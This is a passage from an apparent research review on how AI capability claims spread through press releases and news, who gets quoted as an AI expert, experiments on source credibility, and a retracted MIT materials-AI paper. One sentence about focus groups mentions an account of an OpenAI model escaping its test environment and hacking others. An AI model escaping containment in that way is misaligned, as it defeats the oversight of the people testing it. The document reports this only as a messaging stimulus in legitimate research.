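Bott and colleagues then tried caveats that made no sense. After a story about testosterone and empathy, some participants read that "one caveat" was extra activity in a brain area, which had no bearing on the conclusion. Perceived confidence still fell by about 6 points. People apparently respond to the word "caveat" as well as to what the caveat says. This helps a writer who has a technical limitation to explain, but it also means a vague disclaimer can make a writer look careful without telling readers what might be wrong.

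With full-length press releases, the effect on perceived confidence was smaller, at 0.36 standard deviations. The topic changed interest by about 10 points out of 100, while caveats barely changed it. In a mock newsroom, 29 journalism students chose which of 16 releases deserved a story, and neither caveats nor cautious wording had a detectable effect on their choices. Of the 628 reasons they gave, the most common were the appeal of the topic, the size of the audience and novelty, and only a handful mentioned a caveat.

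Bott and colleagues didn't measure whether caveats correct people's beliefs. They asked how confident the researchers were, and a reader can notice that a scientist is being cautious and still be convinced that testosterone reduces empathy. The rewritten stories in the trials by Boutron and colleagues did lower belief, but they combined caveats with many other changes. Interest in a story is also different from its reach, and people on social media seem to share posts about scientific findings less often when the posts express more uncertainty.

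### From health research to AI companies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from health research, much of it from one group in Cardiff, so applying it to AI is an inference. The biggest obstacle is that the method needs a paper to compare with the publicity. When an AI company launches a model, it usually publishes a blog post, sometimes with a system card, a document describing how the company tested the model and what risks it found. The post is often both the announcement and the main source of evidence. Press-release research defines exaggeration as claiming more than the paper does, so without a separate paper, a post can't count as exaggerated, even if it goes far beyond what the tests supported.

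The post can be compared with the system card, but the card isn't an independent baseline, because the same company chose the tests, ran most of them and wrote both documents. Even if the two agree, both may overstate the model's abilities, just as the 16 medical releases repeated the spin in their abstracts.

These kinds of exaggeration have counterparts in AI. Suppose a system card reports that a model answered 90% of the questions in a bookkeeping exam correctly, the blog post says the model has expert-level accounting skills, and a headline says AI can do an accountant's job. Inferring job performance from exam answers is a little like inferring effects in people from studies of mice. The inference may turn out to be justified, but the exam result doesn't show that the model can do the job.

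The link between press releases and news probably carries over from medicine to AI. A reporter on launch day has little time and may not have used the model, so the company's wording is the easiest to repeat. The release's influence may fade faster than in medicine if anyone can use the product, because customers and independent testers can publish their own results within days, which they can't do for an unreleased model.

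The effect on belief may also carry over to AI news. Readers in the trials by Boutron and colleagues didn't know the names of the drugs, and most people similarly know nothing about an AI model on the day a company announces it.

A third of British health releases exaggerated in 2011, but the rate for AI announcements could be higher or lower. A company's post is there to sell the product, which is a reason to expect more exaggeration than in a university release. But customers soon find out if a product doesn't work, and a company that misleads its investors may face legal trouble, which are reasons to expect less.

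Press releases could spread dismissive claims in the same way. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit showed that the overstatement is often already in the paper's abstract, so comparing a press release with the paper could miss it. Their audit covered research papers and Oh's covered leaderboards, so neither measured exaggeration in company announcements or tracked whether it reached the news.

A study of AI announcements could adapt the Cardiff method by grading the strongest capability claim in the company's post, the system card and the resulting news stories, then comparing all three with independent test results available on the same day. Some claims would be impossible to grade because no outsider had access to the model. Researchers could also ask companies to let them vary the caveats in their posts. Bott and colleagues' results suggest that caveats would do little to reduce ordinary readers'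 interest. But launch posts are also written for customers and investors, and Bott and colleagues didn't test how those groups react to caveats.

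## Whom does the news present as an expert on AI?

A press release can suggest a speaker, but the reporter decides whom to quote and how to describe them. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have counted whom reporters quote in stories about AI, which shows who gets to make claims about AI's capabilities in the news.

### Executives and professors with company ties

Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. A third of the individual sources came from industry and 17% from universities. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A story about a product launch almost has to quote the company, so the choice of topics probably explains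 much of the choice of sources.

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, then asked which academics appear in the news. For *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), its researchers used Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, to find the 150 most-cited academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States who listed AI or a related speciality and had a university email address. They counted how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets had mentioned each of them in connection with AI between 1980 and September 2019.

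Of the 300 scholars, 49 (16%) had ties to a company as well as a university. These 49 received 65% of the news mentions but 18% of the citations. On average, each got more than nine times as many mentions as a scholar without such ties. A statistical model that adjusted for citations, field, gender and career length put this ratio at about 35 in Britain and 21 in the United States, though both estimates are very uncertain.

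The model showed no relationship between citations and news mentions. In each country, the ten most-mentioned scholars received at least 70% of all mentions. The ten most-cited scholars received 7.5% of mentions in Britain and 3.6% in the United States. More than half of the sample had no mentions.

The study included only people who were already among the most cited in the field, with no obscure researchers for comparison, so it doesn't prove that reporters ignore academic standing. It also can't show that working for a company gets a scholar into the news. Companies may hire scholars who are already famous, as the Reuters Institute acknowledges. The totals presumably also include mentions from before a scholar joined a company.

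All 49 people in the sample had a university address, so a reporter could accurately have called any of them an academic without mentioning their company affiliation. Many readers would then have taken that person for an independent observer.

### Why reporters return to the same names

The Reuters Institute also interviewed British technology journalists, who gave mostly practical reasons for their choices. Finding a new source takes time, and the new person may not say anything usable. One journalist admitted that "once you find somebody who has got a plausible manner and speaks well", you tend to stick with them for too long. Reporters at some tabloids and online outlets also have to meet traffic targets, which encourages them to return to topics that have drawn readers before.

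Some reporters take quotations from press releases or other outlets' articles. A tabloid reporter described rewriting such material as close to stealing. Several outlets can thus quote the same interview, and a reader who sees a professor quoted in five outlets may assume that five reporters independently judged the professor worth consulting.

Companies make themselves easy to quote. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Many university press offices can't match companies' efforts. Companies have also hired many of the academics a reporter might otherwise call for an independent view.

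These reasons have little to do with whether the speaker is competent to judge the claim. A reporter who chooses sources because they answer the phone quickly and speak in short sentences may find an excellent scientist, but only by luck.

Calling a technology "AI" may itself change whom reporters quote. *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier stories about automation commonly quoted government officials and administrators, but that reporters shifted to technology executives once "AI" became the usual way to frame such stories.

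### More recent counts

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry, and the rest came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere.

The sample covers one newspaper over three months that included Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a story involving many people from technology companies. The figure may therefore be too high for the newspaper's AI coverage in general, and it is weak evidence about other outlets.

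Studies of European newspapers found more of a balance between business and science. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues studied ten German newspapers and magazines from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to April 2024. They identified 1,247 speakers who commented on the technology behind chatbots, counting a person once for each article in which they appeared. Businesses and scientific organisations each supplied about 30%. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the most frequent speakers, each made up less than 3%.

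In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) analysed 1,588 articles from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The articles date from November 2020 to November 2022, just before ChatGPT's launch. They recorded who offered each interpretation of AI, such as "AI will boost the economy". Journalists offered 63% of the interpretations, business people 13% and scientists 12%. Studies that count only quotations leave out the journalists' own interpretations.

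The table compares the four counts. For Zai and colleagues, it leaves out the journalists' own interpretations and recalculates the other shares.

| Study | Outlets | Period | Business | Science or universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British | Eight months, published in 2018 | 33% | 17% |
| Zai and colleagues | Eight in four countries | Nov 2020 – Nov 2022 | 36% | 31% |
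| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German | Nov 2022 – Apr 2024 | 30% | 30% |
| Barakat | *New York Times* | Jan – Mar 2024 | 67% | Under 33% |

The figures don't form a trend, because the studies cover different countries and count different things. The method of counting can also greatly change the result. When Zai and colleagues used software to pick out names, politicians seemed to be the most prominent group, at 33%, but they made up only 3% when people read the same coverage and noted who was interpreting AI. The software had included people whom the articles mentioned but who offered no view of AI.

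Lüders and colleagues also divided the speakers in German coverage by what they know, distinguishing people who can build AI systems from people who can explain how the systems work and where they fail. Among the speakers they classed as having some relevant expertise, 41% were builders, 20% were explainers, and 25% assessed AI's ethical or social consequences. About half of that last group were scientists. Newspapers quoted scientists as often as business people, but often about AI's effects on society, so readers got relatively few independent judgments of what the systems could do.

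This division is only tentative, partly because the people classifying the speakers agreed less often than they should have. The researchers also credited speakers with expertise in developing AI largely because of where they worked, much as newspaper readers do. Under their rules, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, counts as an expert because Google develops AI, even when he is quoted comparing AI to fire.

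*OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a report by the media-monitoring firm Carma, covers 12,000 articles from 2025, drawn from 500 outlets in 37 markets. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of individual companies and Anthropic 4%. The report measures how much attention companies got, not whom the articles quoted, but a reporter who writes mainly about one company will hear mainly from its staff and critics.

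### How the tone changes with the speaker

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, dating from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT. The researchers recorded whether each article put more emphasis on AI's benefits or its costs, which included technical failings as well as social harms. They also recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the product under discussion, and counted university researchers describing their own system as having one.

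| Sources in the article | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake, or no sources | 41 | 12% | 71% |
| At least one current company representative | 155 | 51% | 30% |
| At least one outside researcher or technical expert | 134 | 43% | 34% |
| At least one former company employee | 32 | 31% | 56% |
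| At least one politician or official | 35 | 14% | 63% |
| At least one activist | 8 | 13% | 88% |

Each of the 208 articles falls into exactly one of the first three rows, while the other rows overlap. The speakers may not have caused the large gap between 71% and 12%, because an article's topic can determine both its speakers and its tone. For example, a reporter calls the developers for a story about a useful new product, but calls the people harmed for a story about biased software.

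A person's job title is a poor guide to whether they have a stake in the AI they describe. Articles that quoted researchers outside companies were only slightly less positive than articles that quoted company representatives, partly because many of the researchers were describing systems they were developing themselves. Such researchers want their systems to work and may also want more funding for them.

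Reporters can also raise criticisms themselves. When the only people quoted had a stake in the product, 38% of *New York Times* articles still emphasised costs, compared with 7% of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Close reading showed that the journalists were stating their own objections.

Zai and colleagues found a similar pattern in the four countries they studied. Politicians and business people were the most euphoric about AI, and scientists were also favourable more often than not. Members of civil society, such as digital rights campaigners, were the most critical. Based on these figures, quoting a professor instead of an executive would make a story less promotional only if the professor wasn't working on the product.

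### Is the coverage inflated or cautious?

Researchers disagree about whether quoting so many company speakers makes the coverage too enthusiastic. In the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen reviews the research and concludes that industry sources tend to lead the coverage, which often takes claims about what AI can do at face value. Nielsen also co-wrote the 2018 study of British outlets, so the review isn't an entirely independent check on that study.

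Vicsek and colleagues found little hype in the three American newspapers. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor disappointment, though disappointment was more common. Grand promises usually took up a sentence or two and were linked to someone developing the product. Over half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. That study also found less hype than critics had assumed, but the newspapers presented AI's arrival as inevitable. One of the researchers thinks this served the interests of large technology companies.

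News coverage of AI became more alarmed in tone after ChatGPT's launch. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, published in the six months before the launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Language about warnings became three times as common in sentences that mentioned AI, and leaders and experts seemed to play a bigger part in the coverage. In a sample of sentences about danger, the share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds.

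The caution seems to be partly regional. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to identify the morals of 8,924 articles about AI that 12 English-language news organisations published between January 2022 and September 2024. North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely than articles from China, India and the Middle East to have a moral about caution, a category that included words such as "risk", "privacy" and "responsibility". Adjusting for how negative the articles were reduced the gap to 5 points.

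Piper and Pearman conclude that much of the difference reflects the general negativity of North American news. They also had the models rate articles that came up in the same searches but were mainly about something else. The models classed 41% of the North American ones as negative, compared with 15–25% elsewhere. For articles about AI, the figures were 33% and 13–15%.

The adjustment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published prompts asked how the story portrayed AI, not how gloomy the story was overall. Stories that portray AI badly will tend to have cautionary morals, so adjusting for that portrayal removes part of the difference the researchers wanted to explain. The articles on other subjects are better evidence of general negativity, although the prompts for those articles also asked about AI.

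Nielsen's conclusion can be right even if the coverage is cautious in tone, because a negative story can still exaggerate what AI can do. A story headlined "AI will wipe out accountants, union warns" is negative, but it presents the company chief's entire forecast as true. A newspaper that dwells on AI's failures may understate what AI can do. To find out whether coverage inflates AI's abilities, researchers would have to compare each claim with the evidence available at the time, and none of these studies did so.

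Who counts as an expert also depends on the question a story addresses. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* most often discussed the technology's effects on society and the economy. An engineer who can explain why a model makes mistakes may have no expertise in those effects.

### What the labels leave out

The forecast that AI will do most of an accountant's work by 2028 is a useful test of the labels reporters give the people they quote. Judging it takes some knowledge of what current systems can do, how fast they are improving, what accountants do and how quickly firms adopt new software, and few people know all of this.

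Barakat noticed that the *New York Times* called some people from technology companies "AI experts" but called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". Barakat thinks "outside" implies that real expertise lies inside companies. But science reporters have long used the word for someone who didn't work on the study in question, and a reader may take it as a sign of independence. Barakat gives a few examples rather than a count, so it isn't clear how consistently the newspaper made this distinction. Lüders and colleagues point out that journalists may also call people experts when they know a lot about a related subject, such as regulation, but have no special knowledge of AI itself.

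Reporters use the label "godfather of AI" for Geoffrey Hinton, and also for Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with him for their work on neural networks. Readers learn from the label that the speaker helped to invent the methods behind current systems, but not whether he has tested a recent one on a set of accounts. The label also makes him seem to speak for the field, although the three men disagree. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, while LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, so a reporter could attribute either view to "a godfather of AI".

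Three 2024 Nobel laureates often comment on AI. Geoffrey Hinton shared the physics prize for work on neural networks, Demis Hassabis shared the chemistry prize for using AI to predict protein structures, and Daron Acemoglu shared the economics prize for research on how institutions affect prosperity. The label "Nobel laureate" doesn't tell readers whether they are hearing from a computer scientist, the head of an AI company or an economist. On the accountancy forecast, Acemoglu might know the most about how firms replace workers, and Hassabis the most about unreleased models. The label also leaves out that Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which competes to sell the technology.

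The label "former OpenAI researcher" suggests both inside knowledge and freedom to speak. It leaves out what the person worked on, when they left, whether they still own shares and whether they now work for a competitor. Someone who studied AI policy at the company may have had no part in training its models, and a researcher who left in early 2024 won't have inside knowledge of the systems it built afterwards. Lüders and colleagues distinguish insiders, who can reveal what happened at a company, from experts, who can explain the technology. A former employee may be the best source on whether managers ignored a safety warning but only an ordinary source on what AI will do by 2028.

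The label "an MIT study" names a university instead of a person. At least one author presumably works or studies there, but readers can't tell from the label in which department, who paid for the work or whether other researchers reviewed it. Universities don't normally check or endorse their researchers' conclusions, so the conclusions are the researchers' own. The word "study" could mean a randomised experiment, a survey or a few dozen interviews. For a capability claim, readers also need to know which model the researchers tested and when.

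Reporters could replace "a leading AI expert" with a more informative label that still fits in the sentence, though perhaps not in the headline. "An auditor who has used the software for six months" shows how the speaker would know whether the software can do the work, even though it mentions no prize or famous institution. "A machine-learning professor who advises the company" shows both the speaker's expertise and what the speaker might gain.

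## Does the speaker's identity change what people believe about AI?

Very few researchers have tested whether the labels reporters choose affect what readers believe about AI. Only two experiments seem to have kept a claim about AI the same while randomly varying who made it, and only one has published results. No experiment seems to have compared how readers respond to claims from a Nobel laureate, a chief executive, a professor and a former employee, although all four appear in AI news.

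### A scientist or a news article

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts about AI and the environment, or no text. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The other two read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. For both the positive and the negative claims, one text cited a scientific study or a scientist, while the other attributed the same claims, in almost the same words, to "a recent news article".

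Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). People who had read nothing averaged 8.5. The table shows how much the average among each text's readers differed from that group's average, on this question and four others with scales of the same length.

| Question | Positive, scientist | Positive, news | Negative, scientist | Negative, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
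| AI's effect on the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | −0.7 | +4.3 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −2.5 | −6.0 | +7.6 | +3.3 |
| Support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling | +14.5 | +16.4 | −4.5 | −8.1 |
| Preference for an AI-enabled fridge | +16.8 | +7.7 | −4.2 | −4.1 |

The message had a large effect on beliefs about the environment, but the source had almost none. The scientist moved these beliefs about one point less than the news article did, averaged over the two messages. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly six points less to four points more, so a large advantage for the scientist is unlikely.

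The sources differed significantly only on the question about fridges, where the scientist's positive message had more effect. Brodeur and colleagues measured 14 outcomes for two messages, so chance alone would produce about one such result.

Before the experiment, people in the comparison group trusted information from scientists more than information from news media, rating them 74 and 47 out of 100 on average. Readers only partly accepted the texts' claims. When asked what the positive text claimed about AI's effect on the environment, they gave ratings above 70, but their own beliefs rose only to about 29. They discounted the claims by about the same amount whichever source they saw.

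The two sources may have been too similar for a credential to matter. Brodeur and colleagues describe the news version as news media reporting on scientists' findings. A reader who sees a figure as exact as 29.2 terawatt-hours will probably assume that a researcher calculated it, even if the text mentions only a news article. So both groups may have thought they were reading science, one of them second-hand. The text also gave the scientist no name, university or prize, and neither source had an obvious stake in the claim. The head of a company that sells energy-saving software for buildings would provide a sharper contrast.

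Brodeur and colleagues planned to check whether the results varied with people's trust in scientists and in news media, but left this for later work. An average near zero could hide a real effect if the scientist was more convincing to people who trust scientists and less convincing to people who distrust them.

### Six sources on Chinese social media

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the other experiment, which tested a wider range of sources. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post about an AI risk on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Depending on the group, the post appeared to come from an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or science influencers. Zhang released the raw data in June 2026, but no article reporting the results seems to have appeared.

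Every post described a risk, so the AI companies' posts warned about their own technology, much like the company heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement. If readers found the companies as credible as the scientists, it may be because the companies were speaking against their own interest.

Zhang measured how credible readers found the posts, their fear of AI, and their trust in AI and in science, but did not ask how likely they thought the risk was. Even the full results will therefore provide little evidence on whether the source affects belief in the claim. About 106 people saw each source, enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two sources about 80% of the time, but too few to detect a small difference reliably.

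Polls are no substitute for such experiments. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that 54% of Americans trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI. For AI company chiefs, 13% trusted them "a lot" and 34% didn't trust them at all. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Americans' trusted sources of guidance on AI safety include university researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists, while one in five people trust nobody.

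Trusting someone to make decisions about AI is different from believing what they say it can do. A reader might not want Sam Altman to write the rules for AI but still believe him about what OpenAI's next model can do.

### Changing the message instead of the speaker

Far more people have taken part in experiments that vary what a message says about AI than in experiments that vary who says it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on message content, with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

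The headlines about catastrophe made people more inclined to think AI could cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests. This is one of the few measures of belief in an AI ability, although the question's wording, "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, mixed ability with likelihood.

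If five alarming headlines in a row move belief by only a quarter of a point, changing the speaker's title in one headline will probably move it less. Researchers would need a large sample to detect an effect that small.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictitious politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The share willing to sign a petition on the subject was also about 3 points lower among people who read the optimistic or balanced statement.

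Battiston and colleagues interpret the lower willingness to sign as an effect of politicising AI. But every statement came from a politician, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the politics from that of the arguments. A version with an economist making the same arguments would help separate them.

Campaigners have mostly tested themes rather than speakers. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. They wanted messages that would get people to act, which is different from changing what people think AI can do. A parent might believe that AI could become uncontrollable and still be quicker to sign a petition about children's chatbots.

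Wording seems to matter less than substance. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about chatbot technology or recommendation systems. Some read a version with human-like language, such as a statement that nobody understands how the models "think", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions, and on the other it was inconclusive.

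Another 97 people read articles about AI's dangers. Afterwards they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed. The result for safety testing is less certain than the one for society, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading but the same question about society both times.

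These experiments may understate how much the speaker matters, because most of the participants had several sentences or pages to go on. Under the elaboration likelihood model, a credential should matter more when readers have little else to judge, as with a one-line forecast in a headline.

### When a message cites experts

Some tests have included an appeal to experts among other arguments. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (AI Impacts, 2024) describes an informal poll in which Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each person then read one of eleven arguments and estimated again. One was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

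On average, the real arguments raised participants' risk estimates by about 1.3 percentage points. The argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader who commented on the results suggested this was because the argument implied that experts put the risk at about 5%, while participants had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. If so, the appeal to authority may have led participants who deferred to the experts to lower their estimates, the opposite of what its writers intended.

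With about 45 people per argument, the ranking could easily be due to chance. The poll is more useful as a warning about how to measure persuasion, because people rated the dummy argument about music the third most compelling even though it had no bearing on extinction. Presumably they rated it highly because it was a decent argument about music.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes focus groups from the summer of 2026 that tested two reasons to worry about catastrophic AI risks. In the first round, participants heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of these risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the second round, the researchers replaced the three men's warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and this persuaded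 people much more.

A real incident is better evidence than a warning from someone who sells the technology, so the participants may have been reasoning well. But the researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds. In the second, for example, they acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. They didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, either. All three speakers run AI companies, so we can't tell from the first round how conservatives would have reacted to the same warning from a scientist with nothing to sell.

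### Studies without a comparison group

In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Georgiadis (2023) asked 500 people to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after showing them an article or a video about the danger. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

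The videos included a warning from Elon Musk and a CNN item about the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI could end the human race. The speakers' fame might explain why videos did better, but so might the pictures, the voices or the arguments. Everyone in a given survey also saw the same item, so the results don't show how it would have done with an unknown speaker.

A study at Harvard has the same problem. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk there based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. He spoke for 13 minutes, spent about 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions from the audience.

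*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the responses of 89 people, from an audience of about 180, who answered the same survey before and after the event. They chose from seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% of people chose the same range both times.

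People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The people who knew least about the subject were the most impressed. They may have been swayed by the authority of an author speaking at Harvard, but they were also hearing many of the arguments for the first time, which would produce the same pattern. Everyone heard the same speaker in the same place, so the study can't separate the influence of Soares, Harvard and the arguments.

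The two surveys can't establish how much of the rise the talk caused. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the average rise would be too high. There was also no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk, which would have shown how much answers drift anyway. Even a small drift matters because moving one answer range can mean a change of 20 percentage points.

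The event's organisers posted a recording online, so it would be fairly easy to test whether the venue's authority affects what viewers believe. Researchers could show the recording to randomly chosen viewers, introducing it to some as a Harvard event and to others as a discussion at a local library, with the university's name edited out. A third group could watch something unrelated. To test the effect of the speaker's authority, the researchers could vary how they introduced Soares.

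### The missing experiment

A better test for news coverage would give people the same capability claim from different speakers. Researchers should be able to check the claim, so they can tell whether a credential led readers towards the truth or away from it. Suppose an independent tester has found that an AI system prepares a small company's accounts without serious errors about half the time. Some participants would read a short news story with someone's inflated claim that the system almost always gets the accounts right. Others would read a dismissive claim that it almost never does.

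The speaker would have the same invented name in every story, and half the stories would add that the speaker is a professor of machine learning at a famous university. Using a real laureate such as Geoffrey Hinton would be more like real news coverage, but many readers already have opinions about him, and researchers shouldn't attribute false claims to him. Later versions could identify the speaker only as a "Nobel laureate", "AI company chief" or "former employee", as headlines often do.

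The stories would also vary whether the speaker had a vested interest in the claim. Someone who praises the system might own shares in the company that sells it, while someone who dismisses it might own a business that trains accountants. The other stories would state that the speaker has no financial ties to either kind of company. This information should come before the claim, since Hey and colleagues found that a source's credibility had no effect on later judgements when people learned about it afterwards. The experiment would test whether ordinary readers discount a speaker's claims when the story mentions an interest but nobody points out the motive.

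Two claims, two levels of credential and two levels of interest make eight versions of the story. A ninth group would read a neutral description of the system with no claim about how well it works, so that researchers could tell whether the speakers had convinced anyone.

The main question, which wouldn't mention the speaker, would be how many out of 100 small companies this system would prepare accounts for without a serious error. Researchers could then compare each group's answers with the tester's result. To measure behaviour, they could also let participants choose whether the AI system or a human bookkeeper does a bookkeeping task, with a small bonus if it is completed correctly. Participants should rate the speaker's expertise and trustworthiness last, so that these questions don't draw attention to the speaker too early. Two weeks later, the researchers would ask the main question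 again to see whether any effect had lasted, and then tell everyone the true result.

Existing experiments suggest that a credential's effect on belief is small, so the study would need a large sample. A sensible target is an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, or 2.5 points out of 100 if the answers have a standard deviation of 25. About 3,100 people across the eight versions would give an 80% chance of detecting an average credential effect of that size. Testing whether a vested interest weakens the credential's effect would take four times as many people, or about 12,500, to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two effects. A ninth group of the same size as the others would bring the total to roughly 14,000.

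This is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi and Battiston and colleagues each recruited more than 10,000 people. Participant payments for the first round would cost about $10,500 at the 75 cents per person that Brodeur and colleagues paid. Asking for an estimate both before and after the story could halve the number of people needed if the two answers correlated strongly, but it might encourage people to stick to their first answer.

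Researchers should also repeat the experiment with other tasks, such as translating a contract or reading an X-ray. Readers may defer to a machine-learning professor about X-rays but trust their own judgement about a task they do every day.

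## What part have credentials played in the spread of inflated claims about AI?

Five well-documented cases show how inflated claims about AI spread, and how both the claim and the credential attached to it can change as people repeat them. Four of the claims exaggerated what AI could do, and one exaggerated a risk.

### The materials-discovery paper

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper about a large, unnamed American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists who develop new materials. The tool had supposedly led to 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more prototypes, with most of the benefit going to the scientists who were already the best.

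The *Wall Street Journal*'s headline described him only as a "26-year-old", but the photograph and quotations gave the work authority. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* recounts that he was pictured beside two MIT professors, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and the labour economist David Autor. Acemoglu called the work "fantastic" and Autor said he was "floored".

Even a careful reader might have found Acemoglu and Autor's praise convincing, because the results went against both men's views. Acemoglu doubted that AI makes workers much more productive, and Autor hoped it would narrow income gaps. But both men had mentored the student and stood to share in his success, and their expertise in economics doesn't help much in judging whether a materials company could have produced such data.

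*Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered Toner-Rodgers's paper, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress. NPR's *Planet Money* newsletter called Toner-Rodgers, who was a student, an "MIT economist", which made him sound like a member of the faculty.

Dugan and Lahart (2025) report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that Charles Elkan, a computer scientist who knew the industry, emailed the two professors on 5 January 2025 to challenge the study. Elkan thought the technology was too good for its supposed date. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and couldn't see why either would keep such a success secret. Both companies later told Dugan and Lahart that they hadn't run the experiment or shared any data. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them.

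A specialist could have noticed other warning signs. The BS Detector, whose author trained in materials science, points out that almost every result was neat and statistically significant. Toner-Rodgers had also apparently compared the crystal structures of very different kinds of material on a single scale, which would be hard even for an expert.

On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence" in the data or the research. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings. In the more than four months since Elkan's email, Toner-Rodgers had presented the work at a materials-science workshop. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, had also cited it in a report dated 27 March, which is included in Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

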